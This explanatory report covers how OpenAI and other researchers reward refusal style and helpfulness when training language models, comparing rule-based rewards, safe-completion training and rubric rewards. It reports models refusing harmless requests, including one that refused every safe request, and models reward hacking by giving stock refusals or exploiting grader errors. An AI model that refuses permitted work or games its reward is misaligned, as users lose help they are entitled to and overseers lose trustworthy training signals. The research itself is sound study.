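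The researchers then wrote 21 statements, which they call propositions, covering these types of response. They had observed that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Rules sort each response into one of five classes according to which propositions are true. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the classes work roughly as follows:

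| Class | What puts a response there |
|---|---|
| Ideal | It apologises, states an inability to comply and adds nothing else |
| Minimum acceptable style | It declines with a stylistic flaw, such as citing a policy |
| Unacceptable | It is judgmental, threatening or insulting |
| Illogical | It doesn't follow from the conversation |
| Disallowed | It contains unsafe content |

The refusal about a partner's locked phone would be unacceptable because of its lecture. Without the lecture, it still wouldn't be ideal, because the offer to help with the relationship counts as additional content. A developer who wanted to keep such offers would have to change the rule.

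### From statements to a reward

For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt, the response, a description of the policy and a few examples, and must answer only yes or no. The method uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so a faint hint of judgment might count as 0.3 and an angry lecture as 0.99.

The method also calculates a probability for each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling the results so that the five class probabilities add up to one. This lets a weighted sum reward a combination of traits. For example, if the apology is missing, the product for "ideal" is close to zero even when everything else is right.

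Writing φ_i for these probabilities and w_i for their weights, the total reward is

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σ_i w_i · φ_i(x, y)

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which include unsafe requests. The sum has 20 terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The prompt's category determines which set applies.

To fit the weights, the researchers needed responses with a known ranking. They had a model without safety training write four responses with specified traits for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one response containing the forbidden material. Automatic filters checked each response for the intended traits, and the model regenerated any that failed. The ideal responses also served as examples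 for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

The fitting procedure then minimises a hinge loss. For a pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(x, b) − R_total(x, a))

This loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, and it grows as that gap shrinks or reverses. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

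Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that the helpfulness reward model gives a judgmental refusal 1.2 and a clean one 1.0. Both apologise. The weights are +0.5 for an apology and −2 for judgment, and the grader is certain of its verdicts:

judgmental refusal: 1.2 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.3

clean refusal: 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

The clean refusal was 0.2 behind and is now 1.8 ahead, which meets the margin of 1. The weight on apologies adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the gap, but a refusal that didn't apologise would score lower.

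A less certain grader gives less control. If it assigns judgment probabilities of p to the first refusal and q to the second, the clean refusal leads by 2(p − q) − 0.2, so p must exceed q by at least 0.6 to meet the margin. If p and q are equal, no weight on judgment can put the clean refusal ahead.

The hinge loss ignores pairs that already meet the margin, and the fitting procedure discourages large weights, so the rules tend to have only as much influence as needed. OpenAI's blog post on the research, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, explains that this leaves the reward model with a strong influence on matters such as writing style.

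Each verdict covers the whole response, even though Mu and colleagues describe the method as fine-grained, so PPO has to infer which sentence caused the penalty. A large penalty makes this easier. The same calculation that gave about 200 responses of each kind for a gap of 0.2 would give about three for a gap of 1.8.

### Fewer needless refusals

The main experiments compare three ways of training a model with PPO. The first uses only helpfulness data. The second adds human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third fine-tunes the model on the synthetic ideal responses and then uses the rules.

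Members of the research team then judged the largest models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, so it is high only if both are high. The rules beat human safety data by far more than the statistical uncertainty. Their 1.3-point lead over helpfulness data alone is much less certain, because the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8.

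The mix of prompts also favoured the helpful-only model, since only 70 of the 353 called for a hard refusal. A separate test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier not used in training, rated 85.7% of the helpful-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for the model trained with rules and 98.8% for the one trained with human data.

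The model trained on human data, by contrast, was too quick to refuse. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and declined, while the other two models answered. All three performed about equally well on four tests of general ability, so the rules don't seem to have lowered those scores much.

### Wording and willingness to refuse

The detailed results for refusal style come from medium-sized models, which took about 0.5% of the computing power used to train the large ones. The researchers measured how often these models gave an ideal hard refusal to a prompt that called for one.

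The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for safety and over-refusal in these results. With the headings as printed, the human-data model would be the least safe of the three and would hardly ever refuse a safe request, which contradicts both the text and the large-model results. The table below reverses the headings.

| Training | Ideal hard-refusal style | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
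|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human safety data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Rules | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human safety data and rules | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |

Human data gave by far the best control over style, but the resulting model refused about a quarter of safe requests. Good style is easier for a model that refuses readily. A model that answered every prompt with the same stock apology could score 100% on style, but it would be useless. When the researchers added rules to the reward model trained on human data, the score for ideal style fell by 10 percentage points, but the refusal rate on safe requests also fell, by 16 points.

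The rules therefore helped mainly by separating how to refuse from when to refuse. A reward model trained on human comparisons has to learn both from the same ratings, so it can also reward a well-worded refusal of a harmless question about baseball. With rules, different weights apply to harmful and harmless requests, so "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" earns reward on a request for bomb-making instructions and loses it on a harmless question.

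This works only if the training pipeline sorts prompts correctly. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 85% of the prompts that the pipeline marked for compliance and 90% of those it marked for hard refusal. Where the automatic label is wrong, the rules train the model towards the wrong type of response, even if the grader scores the response accurately.

The style figures also come from the grader that supplied the reward. The researchers used new prompts for the evaluation and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would still score well. The human evaluators identified each response's type but didn't score its style. The human-data model did best on this measure even though its reward never included the grader's verdicts, which is some reassurance. Each figure averages five checkpoints from late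 in training, which smooths out short-term fluctuations but doesn't show how much the results would differ if the whole run were repeated.

### How much the reward contributed

Unlike the helpful-only model, the rules model was trained with examples of ideal responses and the rule-based reward. Further runs with medium-sized models help to separate their effects.

| Fine-tuning on ideal responses | Rules in the reward | Ideal hard-refusal style | Safe requests refused |
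|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| No | Yes | 61.7% | 11.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.7% | 6.3% |

Fine-tuning alone brought ideal style to 56.2%, but reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness reward model then took it back to zero. That reward model scored ideal refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden content similarly, so it didn't reward the policy for keeping the style. The similar scores alone wouldn't explain such a complete loss, however. Perhaps the policy learned to write longer answers to ordinary prompts and then wrote longer refusals too. Whatever the cause, developers can't count on a style from fine-tuning surviving later training that doesn't reward it.

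The rules, on the other hand, had a large effect even without the examples, on a model that started with 0.0% ideal style. A policy usually has trouble learning behaviour that it almost never produces, and partial credit is a likely reason that this one improved. A refusal without a lecture earns more reward than one with a lecture, even if it is still too long to be ideal, so the policy can improve one trait at a time.

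In another run, the researchers left out the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and used the rules alone. The rate of ideal style hardly changed, at 74.4%, but the share of safe requests refused rose from 6.3% to 8.7%. The helpfulness model seems to matter more for preventing refusals of safe requests than for the wording of refusals.

The rules also worked when added to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Training with that reward model alone produced no ideal refusals, and adding the rules raised the rate to 75.2% without any of the new fine-tuning examples. This is good evidence that developers can change the target without relabelling their old data, which is one of the method's main attractions.

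The effect on over-refusal in that experiment is less clear. Mu and colleagues write that the rules reduced it by 10%, but in the table with corrected headings, safety changes by about 10 points and over-refusal falls by only about 1 point. The style result is therefore safer to use.

The method also needed little human labelling. The researchers labelled only 518 responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. When they cut the human safety data to the same size, ideal style fell to 1.2% and the model refused 28.5% of safe requests. The comparison is only approximate because different people labelled the two datasets, but the difference is very large.

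### The reward model that led to refusing everything

OpenAI's first attempt at training on human safety data produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation. The model also had a perfect safety score, because a model that never answers can't provide anything harmful.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt but hadn't specified how often the responses to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal marked as a bad response. The training set contained 2,679 prompts that called for compliance and the same number that called for a hard refusal, so there were roughly 900 examples of bad refusals and 2,700 of good ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Although safety data made up only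 1% of the reward model's training data, it was enough to harm the policy.

To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the worse responses to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. The human-data results in the tables come from this corrected version.

Mu and colleagues argue that rules avoid the problem because the reward directly penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one. This is an advantage because the penalty does not depend on what a large reward model infers from its examples. But the weights also come from comparisons, which must include safe requests with refusals ranked low. The synthetic data can supply these reliably because the researchers choose the type of each response in advance. Some of the advantage may therefore come from planning the data well, which developers could also do with human annotators.

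### Graders, weights and prompts

A weak grader undermines the method even if the rules are sound. The researchers tested graders of four sizes against their own labels, and average accuracy rose with size, from 43.8% to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. On whether a response contains disallowed content, the two smallest graders were right 7.4% and 92.5% of the time. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as one would expect if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. A grader can therefore have high accuracy on a question only because one answer is usually correct in the test set.

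The small and medium graders had almost identical accuracy on judgmental language, at 87.3% and 87.2%, perhaps because both nearly always answered no. If so, the large grader's 91.2% is less of an improvement than it appears.

The researchers trained the same medium-sized policy with each grader. With small graders, the policy refused in good style but too often. As the graders became more capable, it refused fewer safe requests but lost the good style, and only the largest grader gave good results on both. Errors on the proposition about additional content may explain why style got worse with mid-sized graders. An ideal hard refusal must contain no additional content, and the small and medium graders judged this correctly only 8% and 10% of the time.

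With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above an ideal hard refusal in only 0.3% of comparisons on held-out synthetic data. This figure is probably optimistic because the researchers used the rules to filter the synthetic responses, so the remaining examples are likely ones the grader grades correctly.

The size of the weights matters too. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them, giving +1 to an ideal response, +1/3 to one with minor flaws, −1/3 to an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 to a disallowed one. With these weights, only 2.9% of hard refusals were ideal. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%.

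With the smaller weights, an ideal refusal gains 2/3 of a point over one with minor flaws. If the helpfulness model scores the flawed version higher by more than that, the flawed version still gets the higher total reward. The larger weights widen the gap to 6.7 points, which the helpfulness score is much less likely to outweigh, but the model trained with them refused 12.3% of safe requests, compared with 6.3% for fitted weights. The fitted version's better results may not be due to the size of its weights alone, because it could also weight individual propositions, whereas the hand-set version used only the five classes.

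Soft refusals were poor at first because training included only about a quarter as many prompts that called for a soft refusal as prompts that called for compliance. When the researchers made the numbers roughly equal, the style of soft refusals improved without worsening results on the other safety measures. Training the policy on more of the safety prompts also improved hard-refusal style more than it improved safety or reduced over-refusal.

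Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts in training, while keeping the rules fixed, shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal. The developer therefore controls refusals through both the reward and the mix of training prompts.

### OpenAI's later accounts

OpenAI wrote in its post about the method that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. It suggested that rules could also shape a model's personality or the format of its answers. It acknowledged that rules are harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and proposed combining them with human feedback for those tasks.

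OpenAI later described different rewards. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which covers the training of its early reasoning models, a model with access to the written safety policies provides the reward. Developers also taught the model being trained the text of those policies, and an example answer follows "hard refusal style guidelines". Mu and colleagues had split their policies into narrow questions because their graders handled those better, and more capable models may have made that less necessary.

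OpenAI has also changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for GPT-5 that no longer depends on whether the model correctly refused. Refusals now come with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. Under the 2024 rules, those alternatives would have counted as additional content, and a hard refusal that included them would not have been ideal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, still has categories of request that "require refusal or safe completion".

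The aim of avoiding judgment has outlasted the preference for brevity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A response violates the Spec if it begins with ethical questions about the venture instead of getting on with the plan. The essay treats the Spec as a description of intended behaviour and deliberately leaves out exact training methods. It adds that no single method teaches every behaviour, and that safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques.

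In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Mu and colleagues had tried to improve these two outcomes together, but a comparison between finished models can't show which rewards caused the improvement. These later accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI still uses weighted true-or-false rules for refusals.

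## Safe-completion training in GPT-5

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025 to replace rewarding correct refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as rewarding a response for being both safe and helpful. The model can earn reward by giving part of what the user asked for, or by declining and offering something useful instead.

The researchers wanted to fix a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to decide whether to answer or decline each request. They give the example of two prompts that asked o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, for the same information about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one line the prompt that asked how to light the material. Researchers call such requests dual-use, because the answer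 could help a fireworks crew or someone building a bomb.

### Three kinds of response

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. To make the examples, the researchers gave a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. They recorded its reasoning and answer, discarded unsafe answers, and trained the new model to produce the same text from the prompt alone. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's previous method, made its examples in the same way, but its instructions offered only a choice between complying and refusing. The new instructions offer three response modes:

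- A direct answer deals with the request in full, if it is harmless.
- A safe-completion gives high-level guidance without operational detail, if the safety policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it.
- A refusal with redirection politely declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely meet even part of the request.

OpenAI also rewrote its safety policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required models to refuse any prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. Under the new version, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. A model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known ones. But stated intent still matters. The model should courteously refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the policy would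 otherwise allow the information.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

During reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, but not the model's reasoning. One gives a safety score, s, which runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

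r = h · s

A response gets a high helpfulness score if it does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well it does the user's task. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives.

Suppose one response gives the user everything and severely violates the safety policy, so h = 1 and s = 0. Another is completely safe but only partly helpful, with h = 0.4 and s = 1. Their rewards are

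severe violation: 1 × 0 = 0

safe partial answer: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

If the developer instead added the two scores and counted helpfulness double, the order would reverse:

severe violation: 2 × 1 + 0 = 2.0

safe partial answer: 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8

An equally weighted sum would also get this case right, since the safe answer would score higher, 1.4 to 1.0. But it would still give a reward of 1.0 to a safe refusal that is no use to anyone. The product gives that refusal zero, so the model has a much stronger incentive to make its cautious answers useful.

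A completely useless refusal therefore gets the same reward as a severe violation. This probably matters little in practice, because a refusal with even slight indirect value, say h = 0.1, gets a higher reward.

Mild violations are a bigger problem. A full answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns 0.5, which beats the safe partial answer's 0.4. In this example, the full answer wins whenever its safety score is above 0.4. An equally weighted sum also ranks the full answer higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. Squaring the safety score would cut the mild violation's reward to 0.25. More helpful safe answers would also help, since one with h = 0.6 would win without any change to the formula.

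Inconsistent scoring can have the same effect. If a full answer has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0 for safety, it earns 0.5 on average, so the model does better by giving the full answer. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores enforces the policy strictly only for violations that the safety model reliably scores near zero.

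### Two comparisons with refusal training

The researchers compared the two approaches in two pairs of models. They trained the controlled pair with a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and varied only the safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious and judged whether each response was safe. It then rated the safe responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

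In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. It was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

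The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is largely due to the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, a response that only teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that partly answers or offers useful alternatives gets 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by replacing a stock refusal with a more informative one. OpenAI wanted that change, but the higher score doesn't mean the model helped more with the malicious task. The average also leaves out unsafe responses, so full answers that broke the rules didn't raise the refusal-trained models' scores.

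As a check, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model in both pairs when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. The share of its responses that they rated clearly unsafe was lower by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

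When safe-completion models did break the rules, their responses tended to be less harmful. Another automatic grader, without access to the safety policy, rated the severity of unsafe responses. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model's failures also tended to be milder than the refusal-trained model's. On the biological prompts, it was about as safe as the refusal-trained model and about half a point more helpful.

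In the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training slightly reduced safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably low in severity. A reward that can rank a mild violation above a cautious answer could produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

The production pair can't isolate the effect of the reward, because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled pair comes much closer, but its two models also learned from different examples during supervised fine-tuning, which taught one to choose between complying and refusing and the other to use the three response modes. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the reward would take another training run with the new examples and the old reward. The new safety policy may be another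 difference, since the researchers don't say which version the refusal-trained model learned.

OpenAI's earlier experiments with Rule-Based Rewards give some reason to think the reward mattered. In those experiments, the refusal style learned from examples disappeared during reinforcement learning that didn't reward it. But the experiments used different models and a different style of refusal.

### Rewards that put a price on refusing

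Safe-completion training does not assign refusals a fixed value, because the reward for a refusal depends on its content. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that do assign a fixed value. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, on questions labelled risky, benign or ambiguous. They counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unable to" as a refusal.

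| Request | First reward: refuse / answer | Second reward: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

The first reward is designed to score refusing an ambiguous request 1.5 points higher than answering it, whatever the image shows, while the second scores answering higher.

The researchers then used a much larger model to judge whether each response was reward hacking, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a stock refusal. They trained and tested models with and without ambiguous requests.

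| Model size and data | Hacking rate, first reward | Hacking rate, second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no ambiguous requests | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 2 billion parameters, some ambiguous requests | 48.1% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, no ambiguous requests | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, some ambiguous requests | 39.3% | 19.9% |

The first reward led to excessive refusals, particularly when the data included ambiguous requests. It also made responses worse overall. When the data excluded ambiguous requests, the smallest model's average response quality fell by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, average quality rose by 0.21 points.

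The new penalty of −0.2 can't explain most of these improvements. The hacking rate fell by about 17 points even when there were no ambiguous requests and the penalty therefore never applied.

The second reward also halves all the values in the table and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. After the halving, answering an ambiguous request scores only 0.35 more than refusing it. Both rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, so an answer 35 words longer than the refusal loses that advantage. But an answer that contains a quarter of the words in the reference gets a bonus of 1.5. The bonus therefore seems more likely than the new value to have caused the improvement.

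The prices for clear-cut requests may also encourage needless refusals. Suppose the model thinks that a request is risky with probability q and benign otherwise. Under the first reward, refusing beats answering by

6q − 3(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 1/3, so refusing can earn a higher expected reward even if the request is probably harmless. The threshold under the second reward is similar, at about 36%. A developer who sets reward values for refusing therefore has to consider how often the model will be unsure, as well as what it should do when the label is clear.

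Larger models were less prone to hacking, but increasing model size didn't fix the problems with the reward. With 32 billion parameters and no ambiguous requests, the hacking rate was 18.3% under the first reward and 11.9% under the second. Even so, the judge rated 54.9% of the large model's responses under the first reward as worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

Rewarding exact wording caused a similar problem. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one particular refusal sentence regardless of the request, which also encouraged the model to refuse harmless requests. Between 48% and 53% of responses counted as hacking with GRPO, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. After RLOO training, the judge rated 86.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses to benign questions as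 worse than before.

### What the product leaves to its scorers

Safe-completion training lets developers increase how much help a cautious answer contains, but it has no separate control for the answer's tone. Rule-Based Rewards included a separately weighted statement about judgmental language. In safe-completion training, a lecture changes the reward only if it changes the helpfulness or safety score.

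In the refusal about a partner's locked phone, the offer to help with the relationship should now earn reward for indirect helpfulness. The lecture might lower the score by annoying the user, or raise it by passing as safety advice. The second outcome seems possible because the scale that Yuan and colleagues used for evaluation rates a response that educates the user about safety above a bare refusal, but the reward model used in training may have treated lectures differently.

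The fine-tuning data could also teach a preachy tone. In one sample conversation, a user asks about paying only for gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds in a bag. In the model answer, the assistant declines, mentions "the obvious ethical issues", warns about the law and advises the user to save up for the earbuds. Yuan and colleagues present this as a brief explanation followed by a safe redirection. A developer who wanted refusals without moralising would probably rewrite the answer.

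Developers could multiply the reward by a third score, between 0 and 1, for tone, but this would have the least effect on unhelpful refusals, where they need it most. If a lecture scored 0.7 for tone, it would lower the reward for an otherwise perfect answer by 0.3, but the reward for a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2 by only 0.06. A separate penalty, subtracted from the product, could lower both rewards by the same amount.

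According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's training included a separate reward signal for one aspect of tone, based on how sycophantic, or flattering, a response was. None of the safe-completion comparisons measured tone separately, although it may have influenced the human reviewers' preferences.

### The method in later models

The GPT-5 card reports that all GPT-5 models use safe-completions, including gpt-5-main, the faster model without extended reasoning. This model handled requests for illicit content significantly better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, although a manual review found that its failures on sexual exploitation were low in severity.

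OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. The term "safe completions" still appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as a section title, and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra. The shared name doesn't show that training still multiplies helpfulness by safety. In the Astra card, the "safe completion rate" measures only whether the model's responses and actions stay within the safety policies, so a bare refusal could pass.

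The Astra card covers needless refusals separately. It also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to add unnecessarily judgmental caveats, but it doesn't link the better tone to a particular reward.

OpenAI also still adjusts when its models refuse. It trained GPT-6.2 Astra to be more conservative with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries of Astra and Sol for high-risk requests after finding that the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

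## Style classifiers and written rubrics as rewards for tone

Safe-completion training has no separate score for tone. Researchers had already tried scoring each style separately, using classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to be formal or ironic, for example. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained classifiers for sentiment, formality, irony, emotion and toxicity, and used their scores as rewards to train Meta's Llama 2 7B. The model had to continue the first few words of a tweet, film review or Wikipedia article in a chosen combination of styles, such as negative and informal.

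### Rewarding several styles at once

If the reward is the sum of the classifiers' scores, a model that finds it easy to write negatively, for example, can keep raising its reward that way and never learn to write informally. To prevent this, de Langis and colleagues used dynamic weighting, which recalculates the weights for every text, giving more to the style that the text is further from achieving.

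The weights come from the gradient of each classifier's loss, which grows as the text moves away from the target style. If a classifier with two classes gives the target style a probability of p_i, the size of this gradient is proportional to 1 − p_i. The weights and the reward are then

g_i = (1 − p_i) / Σ_k (1 − p_k)

R = Σ_i g_i · p_i

Suppose one text has a probability of 0.9 of being negative but only 0.2 of being informal, while another has 0.55 for both. A plain average gives both texts a reward of 0.55. Dynamic weighting gives the more balanced second text a higher reward, 0.55 compared with 0.28 for the first.

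The paper also gives another formula for the reward, in which each style adds g_i(1 − p_i) if its probability p_i is above 0.5 and subtracts it otherwise. Taken literally, this would give 0.45 to a text with probabilities of 0.55 for both styles and only 0.1 to a text with 0.9 for both. The weighted average seems closer to the stated aim.

The table shows how often the model's texts had both target styles, according to the classifiers.

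| Target styles | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and formal | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Negative and informal | 34.1% | 60.3% |
| Positive and informal | 23.9% | 46.0% |
| Negative and formal | 7.0% | 37.5% |

de Langis and colleagues suggest that rare combinations are harder to learn, partly because the KL penalty holds the model near its original habits. But the odds of a negative, formal text rose about eightfold, more than for any other combination. Its low final rate may have more to do with where it started than with how much the model learned.

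Dynamic weighting seems to have improved only a little on a simpler reward that gives +1 for each style achieved and −1 for each one missed. For negative, informal text, dynamic weighting achieved both styles 60.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the simpler reward and 38.5% when the classifiers' plain probabilities were used as the reward. For negative, formal text, the simpler reward controlled formality better, while dynamic weighting controlled sentiment better.

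For three target styles, the paper reports how often texts had each style, but not how often they had all three. When the targets were positive, formal and ironic, the rates were 85%, 78% and 67%, so between 30% and 67% of texts must have had all three. When the targets were negative, informal and toxic, at most 19% of texts had all three, because only 19% were toxic.

The same classifiers supplied the rewards and the scores, so these rates could include texts that a classifier wrongly judged to have the target style. In a small human study, annotators preferred dynamic weighting to a reward based on the classifiers' raw outputs, for both style and naturalness. The study didn't include the +1/−1 reward, whose results were closer to those of dynamic weighting.

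Training also changed aspects of the text that no classifier rewarded. Negative, formal texts contained more anger than negative, informal ones, and some factual claims in the Wikipedia continuations changed along with the style.

### From classifiers to written criteria

Unlike classifiers, written rubrics don't need labelled examples. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists control over particular aspects of a response as one of the main reasons for using rubrics. Rubric criteria resemble the propositions in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, but developers often write new criteria for every prompt.

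*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the growth of this approach to late 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning was working well on problems with checkable answers, and developers wanted something similar for prompts without them.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. Their basic reward is a weighted sum:

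r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the grader marks criterion j as met and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. Each weight depends on the criterion's label in the rubric: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", meaning a mistake to avoid.

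Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall in their medical and scientific tests. They note that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle. A developer who wants to adjust one trait has a reason to accept some brittleness, because a single rating leaves the grader to decide how much each criterion counts.

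Generic criteria applied to every prompt did worse than criteria written for each prompt. This could be a problem for tone, since a developer often wants the same tone in every response. But generic criteria may fail in medicine mainly because they miss the facts that a particular answer needs, which would matter less for a criterion about lecturing the user.

### Scoring the refusal about a partner's phone

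We can use these weights to score the four-sentence refusal, with and without its last two sentences.

| Criterion | Weight | Refusal with lecture | First two sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly that it can't help | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids lecturing the user | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges that the user may be worried | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Offers relevant help | 0.7 | Yes | No |
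| Apologises briefly | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75** | **2.2 / 3.6 = 0.61** |

The developer wanted to remove lecturing, but the refusal that lectures still scores higher than the plain one because the credit for its offer and acknowledgement outweighs the penalty for the lecture. To make the plain refusal score higher, the developer would have to raise the weight on lecturing above 1.4, well above the weight of an essential criterion.

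The sum does rank the best refusal first, since the original without its third sentence scores 1.0. But if the policy rarely writes that version, and most of its samples are either full refusals with a lecture or plain refusals without an offer, training will favour the refusals with a lecture.

Longer rubrics make the problem worse. With five criteria, the lecture lowers the score by 0.25, but with 20 criteria of the same average weight, it would lower the score by only about 0.06. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can restore the overall scale of the rewards, but the lecture would still account for a smaller share of the differences between responses.

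### A small training run with Autorubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for grading with rubrics and reports a small training run from early 2026. The run used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of how well models follow complex instructions. Experts had written an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 80% of the prompts with GRPO-style groups of eight responses, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and kept 81 for validation.

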